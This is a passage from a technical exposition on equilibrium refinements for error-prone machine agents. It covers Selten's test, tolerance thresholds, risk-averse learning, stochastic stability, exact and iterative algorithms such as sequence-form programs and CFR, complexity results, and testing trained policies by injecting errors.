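If the payoffs contain no other randomness, one such round can be enough. A Player 1 that prefers a will eventually receive 0 for it. If Player 1 rates each action by its average payoff so far, a then falls below b, which has always earned 1. But if the payoffs also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, estimating an action's value to within 0.005 takes about 160,000 trials. The program takes its less favoured action only once in 200 rounds, so it would need about 32 million rounds to try that action often enough.

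Reducing ε too quickly can prevent even the simple version from learning. Suppose ε starts at 0.01 and halves every 100 rounds. Player 2 then plays d only once on average, however long training lasts, and there is a 37% chance that it never does. Player 1 may therefore never find out that a is worse. A slower schedule gives Player 1 more chances to learn, but those chances are far apart while ε is very small.

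Softmax training makes learning the difference harder still. At a precision of 10, Player 2 plays d only once in about 22,000 rounds. If designers then deployed the program with exploration turned off, it would always take the action it rated highest, which would be b if its estimates were exact. But the values of a and b differ by only 0.000045, so small errors in the estimates could just as easily lead it to choose a.

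Even with unlimited data, ε-greedy training prepares a program only for the errors its partners make while exploring, which are equally likely for every action. In the original game with T and B, where M and R both give Player 2 a payoff of zero, a partner that explores uniformly plays M and R by mistake equally often, so T and B give Player 1 the same expected payoff. If the deployed partner plays M by mistake more often than R, Player 1 should choose T, but it could not have learned this in training.

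## Vanishing error rates and actual error rates

Selten's test concerns error rates that shrink to zero, but a robot or software agent errs at a nonzero rate that its designers may be unable to reduce. A policy can be the best choice at every error rate below some threshold but a bad one at the machine's actual rate.

### The proceed/abort game

Suppose two agents each choose to proceed with or abort a joint task, such as lifting a heavy object. If both proceed, each earns 4. An agent that proceeds alone earns −96, and an agent that aborts earns 3 whatever the other does.

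| | Proceed | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 4, 4 | −96, 3 |
| **Abort** | 3, −96 | 3, 3 |

Both proceeding is a strict equilibrium, because an agent that switches to aborting earns 3 instead of 4. It therefore passes Selten's test, whichever errors are more likely. Now suppose the partner intends to proceed but aborts by mistake with probability ε. Proceeding then earns an average of

4(1 − ε) − 96ε = 4 − 100ε,

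and aborting still earns 3. Proceeding is better only if ε is below 1%. At an error rate of 2% it earns 2, and at 5% it loses 1.

Both agents aborting is also a strict equilibrium, and aborting remains the best response unless the partner proceeds by mistake more than 99% of the time. Both equilibria pass Selten's test, although the aborting equilibrium tolerates an error rate 99 times as high as the other does.

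The highest error rate at which a policy is still a best response is its *tolerance threshold*. With one partner and two actions each, the threshold is g/(g + l), where g is what the policy gains over the alternative when the partner acts as intended, and l is what it loses when the partner errs. Here g is 1 and l is 99, so the threshold is 1%. More partners lower the threshold. If ten partners all have to proceed for the task to succeed, each must err less than about once in 1000 attempts. With several wrong actions, the threshold also depends on which one the partner takes by mistake. In the earlier game with actions T and B, T has a threshold of zero if the partner's errors always lead to R.

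Selten's test can also reject a policy that does almost no harm. It rejects the profile (a, c) in the common-payoff game with actions a, b, c and d, although choosing a lowers the expected payoff by only 0.01 at an error rate of 1%. Proceeding lowers the expected payoff by 1 at an error rate of 2%.

This comparison assumes that payoffs in both games are in the same units, but the same contrast can arise within a single game. For example, the proceed/abort game could have a third action, "abort slowly", with a payoff of 3 if the partner aborts and 2.9 if the partner proceeds. It is then a Nash equilibrium for one agent to abort slowly while the other aborts normally. This equilibrium fails Selten's test because a normal abort is better whenever the partner might proceed by mistake. At an error rate of 2%, aborting slowly loses only 0.002 per game compared with the best alternative, while proceeding,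 which passes the test, loses 1.

### Long tasks

If an agent errs independently with probability ε at each of n steps, it makes at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of 0.1% per step gives a 1% chance of an error in 10 steps, about 10% in 100 steps and 63% in 1000 steps. If proceeding in the game above requires the partner to carry out 1000 commands, and a single failed command aborts the task, the partner's error rate per command must be below about one in 100,000.

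Selten's limit keeps the number of steps fixed while the error rates go to zero. As the rates fall, errors become rare over the whole task, and the probability of two errors in one task becomes negligible compared with the probability of one. But at an error rate of 0.1% per step over 1000 steps, two or more errors occur in 26% of tasks.

The difference between vanishing and actual error rates can reverse the choice between two policies. Suppose a supervising agent can either stop a 1000-step job at the first error or let it continue. Stopping loses 1 point. Continuing loses nothing if there is only one error, but 10 points if there is a second. Only continuing passes Selten's test, whichever steps are more prone to error, because a second error becomes far less likely than a first as all the rates shrink. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, however, stopping loses 0.63 points on average and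 continuing loses 2.6. Continuing is better only if the error rate is below about 0.02%.

### Equilibrium at the measured error rate

Designers who know how often their machines err can set the minimum probabilities in the perturbed game to the measured error rates. They then look for a Nash equilibrium of that game, rather than taking the limit as those rates go to zero. Farina and Gatti (2016) propose this in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* for players that cannot perfectly control their moves, such as robots. They show that with two players the problem is in the same complexity class as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the two-player game is zero-sum, linear programming solves it efficiently.

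In the proceed/abort game with a minimum probability of 2% for each action, no agent can proceed more than 98% of the time. Aborting is then the best response to every permitted policy, so in the only equilibrium both agents intend to abort. With a minimum of 0.5%, it is an equilibrium for both agents to intend to proceed, and also for both to intend to abort. The method removes equilibria that are too fragile for the measured error rate, but it does not select among the rest.

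The benefit of switching to the new equilibrium depends on which errors happen. If the 2% rate applies in both directions, one agent sometimes proceeds alone when both intend to abort, and each earns an average of only 1.06. Each would earn 2.02 if both intended to proceed, but this is unstable because either agent could raise its own average to 2.98 by planning to abort. If the only fault is that commands to proceed sometimes fail, neither agent proceeds by mistake, and both earn 3 by aborting. Unlike Selten, designers who use fixed error rates can set the minimum probability to zero for errors that never occur.

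Using actual error rates also requires measuring them precisely. When the true error rate is about 1%, estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 trials. If the machine's error rate is near a tolerance threshold, a smaller sample may not show whether it is above or below.

The harmless profile (a, c) still fails at the measured error rate, because a is not a best response at 1% either. Designers can keep such profiles by looking for an *approximate* equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a chosen amount by switching. With an allowance of 0.05, (a, c) passes at an error rate of 1%, and the profile in which both players proceed fails at 2%.

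### Adding risk aversion

Another alternative adds a safety margin in case partners behave worse than expected. In a *risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium*, which Eric Mazumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025, players randomise as in a quantal response equilibrium but also dislike risk from other players' choices. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, developed a training algorithm based on it. In a common version, a player values a policy at

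−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τu)],

where u is the policy's payoff, E is the average over the other players' actions, and τ measures risk aversion. As τ goes to zero, this value approaches the ordinary average payoff. As τ grows without limit, it approaches the worst payoff that can occur.

Suppose the partner in the proceed/abort game aborts by mistake with probability 0.5%. Proceeding then yields 3.5 on average, while aborting always yields 3, so a risk-neutral player proceeds. A player with risk aversion τ = 0.02 values proceeding at only 2.43 and therefore aborts. For a risk-averse player, proceeding is better only if the partner's error rate is below (exp(τ) − 1)/(exp(100τ) − 1). This threshold falls from 1% without risk aversion to 0.58% at τ = 0.01 and 0.32% at τ = 0.02.

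Gonzales and colleagues also describe this as planning against an imaginary adversary that can change the probabilities of the partner's actions but incurs a larger penalty for larger changes. In the example with τ = 0.02, the adversary would raise the partner's error rate from 0.5% to 3.6%.

Gonzales and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simulated environments. The first is a version of the stag hunt, a standard coordination game, in which agents move around a 9 × 9 grid. Each agent earns 4 if both hunt stag, an agent that hunts stag alone earns 0, and an agent that hunts hare always earns 2. In the second, Overcooked, two agents share a small kitchen and must cook and deliver onion soup without getting in each other's way. One set of agents learned with various degrees of risk aversion, another used quantal response without risk aversion, and a third used Nash equilibrium.

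To simulate an unreliable partner, the researchers gave it a fixed action, such as moving in one particular direction, and made it take that action with some probability at each step. They then measured how much of its undisturbed return the pair kept, averaging over 200 runs at each probability. In Overcooked, with a disturbance probability of 30%, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. The Nash agents, the quantal response agents without risk aversion and the less risk-averse agents all kept less than 40%.

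In the stag hunt, the most risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare, so an unreliable partner hardly affected them. Agents that hunted stag lost much more of their return. But without disturbance, stag hunters earned about 60 per run and hare hunters about 20, so a pair of stag hunters that lost half its return would still earn more. In a single round with a partner that fails to hunt stag 30% of the time, hunting stag yields an average of 2.8 and hunting hare yields 2. The Overcooked results are better evidence because most of the agents had similar returns without disturbance.

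The researchers also paired Overcooked agents with unfamiliar partners trained by a different algorithm. In nearly all pairings with Nash agents, the risk-averse agent earned at least as much as its partner, and moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much. Quantal response agents without risk aversion did about as well as Nash agents, so Gonzales and colleagues attribute the advantage to risk aversion. However, an agent earning more than its partner does not show that the pair cooked more soup.

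The paper defines its main setting, τ, so that higher values make agents more risk-averse, but its account of the experiments describes the low-τ agents as more risk-averse. Reusing the reported values therefore requires checking which convention the code follows. A partner that takes the same wrong action 30% of the time is much less reliable than most machines, and its errors resemble a stuck joystick more than small random slips.

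### Errors that move a whole population

When programs keep adapting to each other after deployment, a single error can change what the others do next. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and an article by Peyton Young from the same year study populations in which this happens. In a simple version, each agent best-responds each round to what the others did in the previous round, but with a small probability ε it does something else. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not vanish as ε goes to zero.

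Suppose 51 agents play the proceed/abort game, each choosing one action to use against all the others. If everyone is proceeding and one agent aborts by mistake, the other 50 each see one of their 50 partners (2%) abort. This is above the tolerance threshold of 1%, so those 50 abort in the next round, and everyone aborts in the round after that. With an error rate of 0.1% per agent, such a mistake happens about once every 20 rounds. The population returns to proceeding only if all 51 agents err in the same round, so it spends almost all its time aborting.

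Both equilibria are strict, so both pass Selten's test, but only aborting is stochastically stable. According to Yildiz's *Learning*, models of this kind select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium in symmetric two-player games with two actions. This is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, proceeding earns −46 on average and aborting earns 3.

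Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this selection depends on assuming the same error rate in every situation. Their example is the following game:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **Action 2** | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

Action 2 is an agent's best response if more than 40% of its partners choose it. In a population of ten, it takes four simultaneous errors to move everyone from action 1 to action 2, and seven to move them back. With equal error rates, the population therefore spends almost all its time at action 2 as errors become rare, even though everyone would earn more at action 1.

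But agents who all earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. Suppose the error rate is ε^α when most agents choose action 1, and ε otherwise. The chance of leaving action 1 is then roughly proportional to ε^(4α), and the chance of leaving action 2 to ε⁷. If α is greater than 7/4, the first chance shrinks faster as ε approaches zero, and the population spends almost all its time at action 1 instead. In very large populations, the critical value of α is 3/2. Bergin and Lipman also mention that error rates may vary because agents may make more computational errors in complicated situations.

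They prove that small error rates, chosen separately for each situation, can bring the population's long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to any long-run pattern it could settle into without errors, such as spending all its time at one particular strict equilibrium. Adding rare errors therefore narrows the predictions only if one knows something about how error rates vary between situations. Selten's test also lets the analyst choose the error rates, but some equilibria, such as (a, c), fail whatever the choice.

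Bergin and Lipman note that the selection does not change if the error rates in different situations differ only by constant factors. This holds as error rates approach zero, but not necessarily at actual error rates. Suppose each of the ten agents errs with probability 0.01% when everyone chooses action 1 and 1% when everyone chooses action 2. The population is then about 55 times less likely to leave action 1 in a given round than to leave action 2. If both error rates fall by a factor of ten, the population becomes about 18 times less likely to leave action 2 than to leave action 1.

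At either pair of rates, the population would leave an equilibrium less than once in hundreds of billions of rounds, so its starting point matters far more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Stochastic stability is a more useful prediction for fragile equilibria, such as both agents proceeding, which a single error can end.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

All these methods assume that the analyst knows the payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, asked which rejected equilibria become acceptable again if the analyst is only nearly certain of the payoffs. Under their standard, a rejected equilibrium becomes acceptable again only if slightly different games have strict equilibria that converge to it.

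If every payoff may be slightly wrong, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in a normal-form game meets this standard, because a small bonus for its outcome makes it strict. A bonus of 0.001 did this for (a, c), but (a, c) still fails with that bonus when the measured error rate is 1%.

A small chance of very different payoffs can also restore equilibria. In the earlier price-war game, backward induction rules out the incumbent's threat to fight a newcomer, because the incumbent earns 0 by fighting and 50 by sharing the market.

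Now suppose there is a 1% chance that conditions are unusual. Under unusual conditions, the newcomer profits from entering even if the incumbent fights, and the incumbent earns 60 by fighting and 50 by sharing. Only the newcomer knows whether conditions are unusual. If it expects a fight, it enters only when they are, so the incumbent is right to fight any entry. Under normal conditions the newcomer stays out, as in the equilibrium that backward induction rejected. The same argument holds if the chance is one in a million.

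Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this kind can restore every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Restoring all of them depends on one player knowing more about another's payoffs than that other player does. Fewer equilibria are restored if players have private information only about their own payoffs and one player's information reveals nothing about another's. The incumbent then knows that fighting would cost it money, so its threat to fight is still not credible.

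Even with these narrower doubts, an equilibrium that is not subgame perfect can become acceptable again. In the earlier game where Player 1 chooses between Out and In, (Out, stop) is one such equilibrium if there is a small chance that Player 1 prefers In followed by D. Player 2 would then conclude from an unexpected In that Player 1 probably has this preference, so stopping is the best response. More equilibria become acceptable again if the doubts about different players can be correlated.

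*A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements* (2007) concludes more broadly that a refinement's only robust predictions are those that hold for every *rationalizable* strategy, so an analyst could make them without the refinement. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what other rational players will do.

### Rewards that are only approximately right

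The reward function that designers give a learning program usually only approximates what they want. If every reward is off by at most η, the difference between two actions' average payoffs is off by at most 2η. Proceeding is better than aborting by 1 − 100ε on average, so it is certain to remain the best response if 1 − 100ε is greater than 2η. If the rewards may be off by 0.1, the partner's error rate ε must be below 0.8%, instead of 1%, to guarantee that proceeding is best.

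When several equilibria are almost equally good, much smaller reward errors can change the policy completely. Gonzales and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose the first action, α if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. A rule that picks the better equilibrium switches from the first action to the second as α passes 1. If one agent estimates α at 0.99 and its partner at 1.01, they choose different actions and earn nothing.

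A risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium changes gradually with the estimated rewards if players randomise enough and are sufficiently risk-averse. Two agents with slightly different estimates then choose nearly the same policy. But when α is close to 1, both agents choose each action about half the time and fail to coordinate in about half of their games.

A reward function can also be accurate in almost every situation but badly wrong in a rare one. Another agent's surprising action may then be a sign of that rare situation, as in the price war, or it may be an execution error. Let θ be the probability of unusual conditions and p the probability that the newcomer enters by mistake under normal conditions. When the incumbent sees an entry, fighting gains it 10 if conditions are unusual and loses it 50 if they are normal, so it should fight if θ is more than about 5p. If θ is 1%, for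 example, the incumbent should fight if p is below about 0.2% and share the market otherwise.

Selten's test sets θ to exactly zero, so every entry counts as a mistake, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues interpret every entry as a sign of unusual conditions. For a designer, both explanations have positive probability, and the best response to a surprising action depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, even if both are tiny. A policy that fails Selten's test may therefore still be right if the reward function is more likely to be wrong about a situation than the other agent is to make a mistake.

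## Computing policies that pass the test

Selten's existence proof gives no quick way to find a perfect equilibrium, but exact algorithms exist for two-player games. They describe policies in a way that keeps the mathematics linear.

### The sequence form

A player with 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million complete plans, so listing every plan soon becomes impractical. The *sequence form* instead records one number for each sequence of the player's own actions. For 20 decisions it needs only 41 numbers, two for each decision and one for the empty sequence, before the player has acted.

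In the earlier one-player game, Player 1 chooses Out, which pays 1, or In, which leads to a choice between G, which pays 1, and B, which pays 0. Let x(In-G) be the probability of playing In and then G, and define x(Out), x(In) and x(In-B) in the same way. These numbers must satisfy

x(Out) + x(In) = 1 and x(In-G) + x(In-B) = x(In).

The probability of G after In is x(In-G)/x(In).

In a game with several players, x(σ) is the product of one player's own action probabilities along the sequence σ. It leaves out chance events and the other players' moves. The probability of reaching an ending is the product of each player's x value for that ending and the probability of the chance events along the way. A player's average payoff is therefore linear in x if the other players' policies are fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, finding an equilibrium policy becomes a *linear program*, a problem of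 maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently.

Farina and Gatti showed that trembles at each decision fit into this form. If every action must have probability at least ε, the constraint is

x(σa) ≥ ε x(σ),

where σa is the sequence σ followed by the action a. In the one-player game, the average payoff is 1 − x(In-B), so Player 1 wants x(In-B) as small as possible. The constraints allow it to fall to ε × x(In), and x(In) can itself fall to ε. Player 1 therefore plays Out with probability 1 − ε and, after a mistaken In, plays G with probability 1 − ε. As ε goes to zero this gives Out and G, the extensive-form perfect policy.

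Miltersen and Sørensen found quasi-perfect equilibria by changing the minimum for each x(σ) to εᵏ, where k is the number of actions in σ. In the one-player game, x(In-B) must then be at least ε² however often Player 1 plays In. Choosing In no longer makes the later mistake more likely, so Out and In are equally good, as quasi-perfection requires. After In, Player 1 still plays G with probability at least 1 − ε. These minimums do not produce every quasi-perfect equilibrium, but Farina reports that Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi later showed that more general polynomials in ε do.

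Giving every sequence the same minimum ε would be simpler, but the result can then fail even subgame perfection. Suppose Out pays 2 instead of 1. In-G and In-B each need a weight of at least ε, so x(In) must be at least 2ε. Player 1 prefers Out and keeps x(In) at exactly 2ε, which leaves ε for G and ε for B. After a mistaken In, Player 1 therefore chooses G and B with equal probability, even though G pays 1 and B pays 0. This holds for every small ε, and therefore in the limit. With Miltersen and Sørensen's minimums, x(In) is ε and x(In-B) is only ε², so Player 1 almost always chooses G after a mistaken In.

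### From a small ε to the limit

When ε is left as a symbol, the coefficients of the linear program are polynomials in ε. Farina calls this a *trembling linear program*. Setting ε to one in a million, solving the program once and rounding the answer may give the wrong result, because the best choice may change at some still smaller ε.

Suppose the opponent makes each mistake with probability ε, and action A earns 1 more than action B if the opponent makes one particular mistake but 10 million less if the opponent makes two. A's average advantage over B is then about ε − 10,000,000ε². When ε is one in a million, this is negative, so the solver chooses B. When ε is below one in 10 million, it is positive, so the limit as ε goes to zero requires A. A larger loss would lower that threshold further, so no fixed ε is safe for every game.

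The exact method identifies an optimal solution of the linear program by listing which variables may differ from zero. This list is called a *basis*, and once it is known, linear equations determine the variables' values. The variables can measure how far each sequence is above its minimum. In the original one-player game, the basis then consists of Out and G, which are above their minimums, while In and B are at theirs. This basis is optimal for every ε below one half. A basis that is optimal for all sufficiently small positive ε is called *stable*. It gives each variable as an exact formula in ε, so the algorithm can take the limit as ε goes to zero.

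As Ganzfried points out, the algorithm has to divide before it takes the limit. In the one-player game, x(In) = ε and x(In-G) = ε − ε² both go to zero, so dividing their limits gives 0/0, which doesn't determine what to do after In. Dividing first gives x(In-G)/x(In) = 1 − ε, which goes to 1.

Farina and Gatti proved that every game has a threshold at which any optimal basis is stable, and that a computer can calculate it in a reasonable time, so in principle it is enough to solve the program once at that value. However, the thresholds are tiny. For a problem with 100 equations, coefficients up to 10 and powers of ε up to the tenth, their formula gives about 5 × 10⁻³⁰². Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the solver needs exact fractions with hundreds of digits. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*,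 describe such algorithms as of theoretical interest only.

In 2018, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, which presents a method that starts with an ordinary value of ε, checks whether the resulting basis is stable, and tries a smaller value only if it is not. They report that it is several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier exact methods and quickly solves games with tens of thousands of nodes. The same approach later made it possible to compute one-sided quasi-perfect policies for a much larger poker endgame.

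### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists call a problem efficiently solvable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PPAD is a class of problems in which a path of easy steps always leads to a solution, but the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

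With three or more players, the probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. The corresponding complexity class is *FIXPₐ*, which covers approximating fixed points.

The first four rows of the table below cover game trees in which players remember their own past, and the last row covers normal-form games. Farina compiled the two-player results on perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria, and Kousha Etessami settled the case of three or more players in 2021. The results on proper equilibrium in general games come from *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

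| Task | Two players, zero-sum | Two players, general | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nash equilibrium | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Find a quasi-perfect equilibrium | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Find an extensive-form perfect equilibrium | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Find a normal-form proper equilibrium | polynomial time | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
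| Check whether a given equilibrium is normal-form perfect | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |

In this classification, finding a refined equilibrium is no harder than finding an ordinary one. Checking a given equilibrium can be harder, because the checker has to decide whether any pattern of trembles supports it, while a search algorithm can choose a convenient pattern and follow it to the limit. For proper equilibrium, checking is NP-hard even with two players. A company that trains a group of agents by some other method may therefore have no efficient way to check whether their policies pass.

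Zhang and colleagues note that the usual measure of approximation, how much a player could gain by switching, does not carry over to perfect and proper equilibria. In the common-payoff game with actions a, b, c and d, nobody can gain by leaving (a, c), but the only perfect equilibrium is (b, c), which is far from (a, c). An approximate perfect equilibrium must have probabilities close to those of an exact one.

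### Algorithms for larger games

*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) reports that linear programming stops being practical once a game tree reaches roughly 100 million nodes, even for ordinary Nash equilibria. Each step takes a lot of computation, and the program may not fit in memory. For large games, researchers prefer methods that improve the policies a little on each of many passes through the tree.

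The best-known algorithm for finding equilibria in games with hidden information is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). *Regret* is the payoff a player loses by following a policy instead of the best alternative. At each information set, CFR keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the current policy. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the policies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

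CFR weights the update at each information set by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play there. If reaching an information set requires a mistake the opponent never makes, the weight is zero and the policy there does not improve. Farina and colleagues solved this by forcing both players to take every action with probability at least ξ. They used CFR+, a faster version of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero. If CFR+ would play three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the modified version with ξ = 0.01 plays them with probabilities 0.689, 0.301 and 0.01. The change adds almost no computation and keeps the same guaranteed speed of convergence.

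Kroer and colleagues made a similar change to the *excessive gap technique*, which replaces each player's abrupt best response with a smoothed one and gradually reduces the smoothing.

Both groups tested their methods on Leduc poker with a deck of ten cards, and Farina and colleagues also used the standard six-card version. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card, then bets in two rounds, one before and one after the dealer reveals a shared card. The baselines were CFR+ and the excessive gap technique without forced mistakes. The researchers measured the largest regret at any information set, calculated as if play had already reached it.

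With ten cards, this regret was about a hundred times as high for the two baselines as for the modified methods. In the six-card game, CFR+ did somewhat better, but its largest regret was still more than ten times that of the modified methods. Forced mistakes had little effect on how quickly the policies approached equilibrium in the original game, until the minimum probabilities prevented further progress.

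The best of the five values tested for ξ were 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.05 and 0.1, players made so many forced mistakes that regret remained fairly high. At 0.001, players learned slowly at decisions they rarely reached because of how CFR weights its updates. For a decision reached only after two mistakes by the opponent, lowering ξ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes each update a hundred times smaller.

These methods find approximate equilibria for a fixed error rate ξ, while Selten's definition takes the limit as errors go to zero. Both papers suggested lowering ξ during the run, but warned that lowering it too quickly could lose the refinement.

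Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, gave the first method of this step-by-step kind that provably converges to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Unlike CFR, it does not need to average the policies, because the latest policy itself converges. The method works on a series of altered zero-sum games. Each one has a minimum probability ε for every action and a penalty on policies that are far from random, which ensures that the altered game has only one equilibrium. At each information set with n actions, the update has the form

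π(a) = (1 − nε) × softmax(a) + ε,

so a softmax chooses the intended action and the ε is the forced mistake.

The penalty has to vanish faster than ε. If ε vanishes first, the method finds a limit of quantal response equilibria, which can fail Selten's test, as an earlier example showed. Bernasconi and colleagues give a zero-sum example in which Player 2 has two actions whose payoffs differ only if Player 1 makes a dominated choice. If ε vanishes first, Player 2 plays each with probability one sixth. In the perfect equilibrium, Player 2 plays the better one with probability one third and never plays the worse one.

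They tested the method on Leduc, the smaller poker game Kuhn, and the bidding game Goofspiel. The baselines were CFR, optimistic online mirror descent, and versions of their algorithm with ε fixed at 0.01 or 0.001 and no penalty. Their main measure was the average regret over all information sets, again calculated as if play had reached each one. The new method beat the others by orders of magnitude on this measure. It also came closest to ordinary Nash equilibrium in Kuhn and about as close as CFR in Leduc, but CFR and mirror descent both came closer in Goofspiel.

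A low average regret can hide a serious weakness. If a policy has no regret at 999 information sets and a regret of 20 at one other, its average regret is only 0.02. The 2017 papers used the largest regret, which would be 20 here.

The experiments may also have reduced the penalty too slowly for some games. The theorem requires the penalty to shrink like a sufficiently high power of ε, and the experiments used the square. If play can reach a decision after one opponent mistake, the effect of a bad choice there on the average payoff shrinks like ε, so it eventually outweighs the penalty. If reaching the decision takes two opponent mistakes, the effect also shrinks like ε², and the policy may go on choosing bad actions there. Deeper games would need a higher power. The theorem gives no bound on how long the policy takes to come close to a perfect equilibrium.

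### Proper equilibrium in game trees

Since then, researchers have extended exact computation to proper equilibria in general game trees. Proper equilibrium is harder to compute because it requires ranking all of a player's complete plans by payoff. Suppose a player has ten yes-or-no decisions, and mistakes in them reduce the payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. All 1024 plans then have different payoffs. If each plan may be at most half as likely as the next better one, the probability of making the mistake that loses 512 is at most 512/2⁵¹², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵².

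The construction in the earlier existence proof would require sorting all the plans. Zhang and colleagues proved that even calculating the probability of one action under this construction can require solving a counting problem with no known efficient method. They instead rank sequences, since a tree has few enough of them to rank directly. For each sequence, they compute the best payoff the player could still get after committing to it, and they require lower-value sequences to be much rarer than higher-value ones. The limits of such policies are proper equilibria.

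Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently reached a related result. They also developed two methods that work for any number of players. Each method starts from an altered game that is easy to solve and follows its equilibrium along a smooth path as the alteration shrinks to zero.

The approach does not extend to every compactly described game. Zhang and colleagues also studied *polytope games*, in which each player's options are the corners of a shape defined by linear constraints. Finding a proper equilibrium in these games is NP-hard, even with two players who always receive the same payoff. They describe polytope games as the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

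For two-player zero-sum games, Ganzfried's 2026 algorithm handles the version of properness that ranks single actions. Its linear program represents the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten actions with only 100 extra variables.

### Correlated equilibria

Programs that learn by reducing their regret approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general. In other games, the record of their joint play tends to approach a *correlated equilibrium* or a looser version of one. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light works similarly when it signals one driver to go and another to stop.

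In the common-payoff game, a mediator could recommend (a, c) half the time and (b, d) the other half. Both players then always earn 1, so neither gains by disobeying. If designers saved only how often each program took each action, the programs would lose this shared signal, choose independently, and reach the bad outcome (a, d) in a quarter of their games.

Even with the mediator's signal, a player told to play a would do better with b if the other player might slip from c to d, because the mediator can coordinate the players' intended actions but not their slips.

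Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defined perfect correlated equilibria in 1996 to rule out such cases. In 2021, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti introduced a version for game trees, in which players err independently at each information set while following a mediator's recommendations. Such an equilibrium always exists, because the mediator can recommend the actions of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Marchesi and Gatti also showed how to find one in polynomial time for any number of players, using a trembling linear program. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding perfect Nash equilibria with three or more players.

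Ordinary regret minimisation does not necessarily lead to these refined equilibria. Two programs that always play (a, c) have no regret, because they earn the maximum in every game. If training forces each to make occasional mistakes, the first program accumulates regret from playing a and can reduce it by switching to b.

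## Testing trained policies by forcing mistakes

The algorithms in the previous section need a complete description of the game. A network that steers a robot from camera images, or a language model that negotiates by text, faces far too many situations to describe completely. Designers can still run such a policy among other agents, inject errors at a known rate, and look for another policy that does better under the same conditions.

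### The procedure

The tester first freezes the trained policies π₁, …, πₙ, so that none of them continues to learn, and then follows these steps:

1. *Choose an error model.* For each agent i, pick a distribution νᵢ over replacement actions and an error rate ε. The agent then behaves according to σᵢ = (1 − ε)πᵢ + ενᵢ.
2. *Train a challenger.* Let the other agents play their noisy policies σ₋ᵢ, and train a new policy bᵢ to earn as much as possible in agent i's place.
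3. *Record the gain.* This is gᵢ(ε) = uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), measured in new games, because a challenger that did well during training may just have been lucky.
4. *Repeat.* Do the same for every agent, for a range of error rates that includes zero, and for other error models.

Ordinary single-agent training works in step 2 because the other agents are frozen. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the remaining agent then faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. This would not hold if the others were still learning.

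The tester must also decide whether agent i itself makes errors. To imitate extensive-form perfection, the tester applies the same errors to πᵢ and bᵢ. To imitate quasi-perfection, the tester lets both execute their actions exactly.

Two earlier games illustrate possible results. In the common-payoff game, the tested profile is (a, c) and the challenger plays b. In the proceed/abort game, both agents intend to proceed and the challenger aborts.

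| Partner's error rate | Gain from b over a | Gain from aborting over proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | −0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.9 |

The gain from b shrinks with the error rate but stays positive however small the error rate, so (a, c) fails Selten's test. The gain from aborting is much larger at 5% but zero at 1% and negative at lower error rates, so proceeding passes. A gain that only approaches zero doesn't show that a policy passes, because this happens in every Nash equilibrium.

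Small gains take many games to measure. If the difference in payoff between the two policies has a standard deviation of 1 across games, it takes about nine million games for a gain of 0.001 to be three standard errors above zero, compared with 3,600 games for a gain of 0.05.

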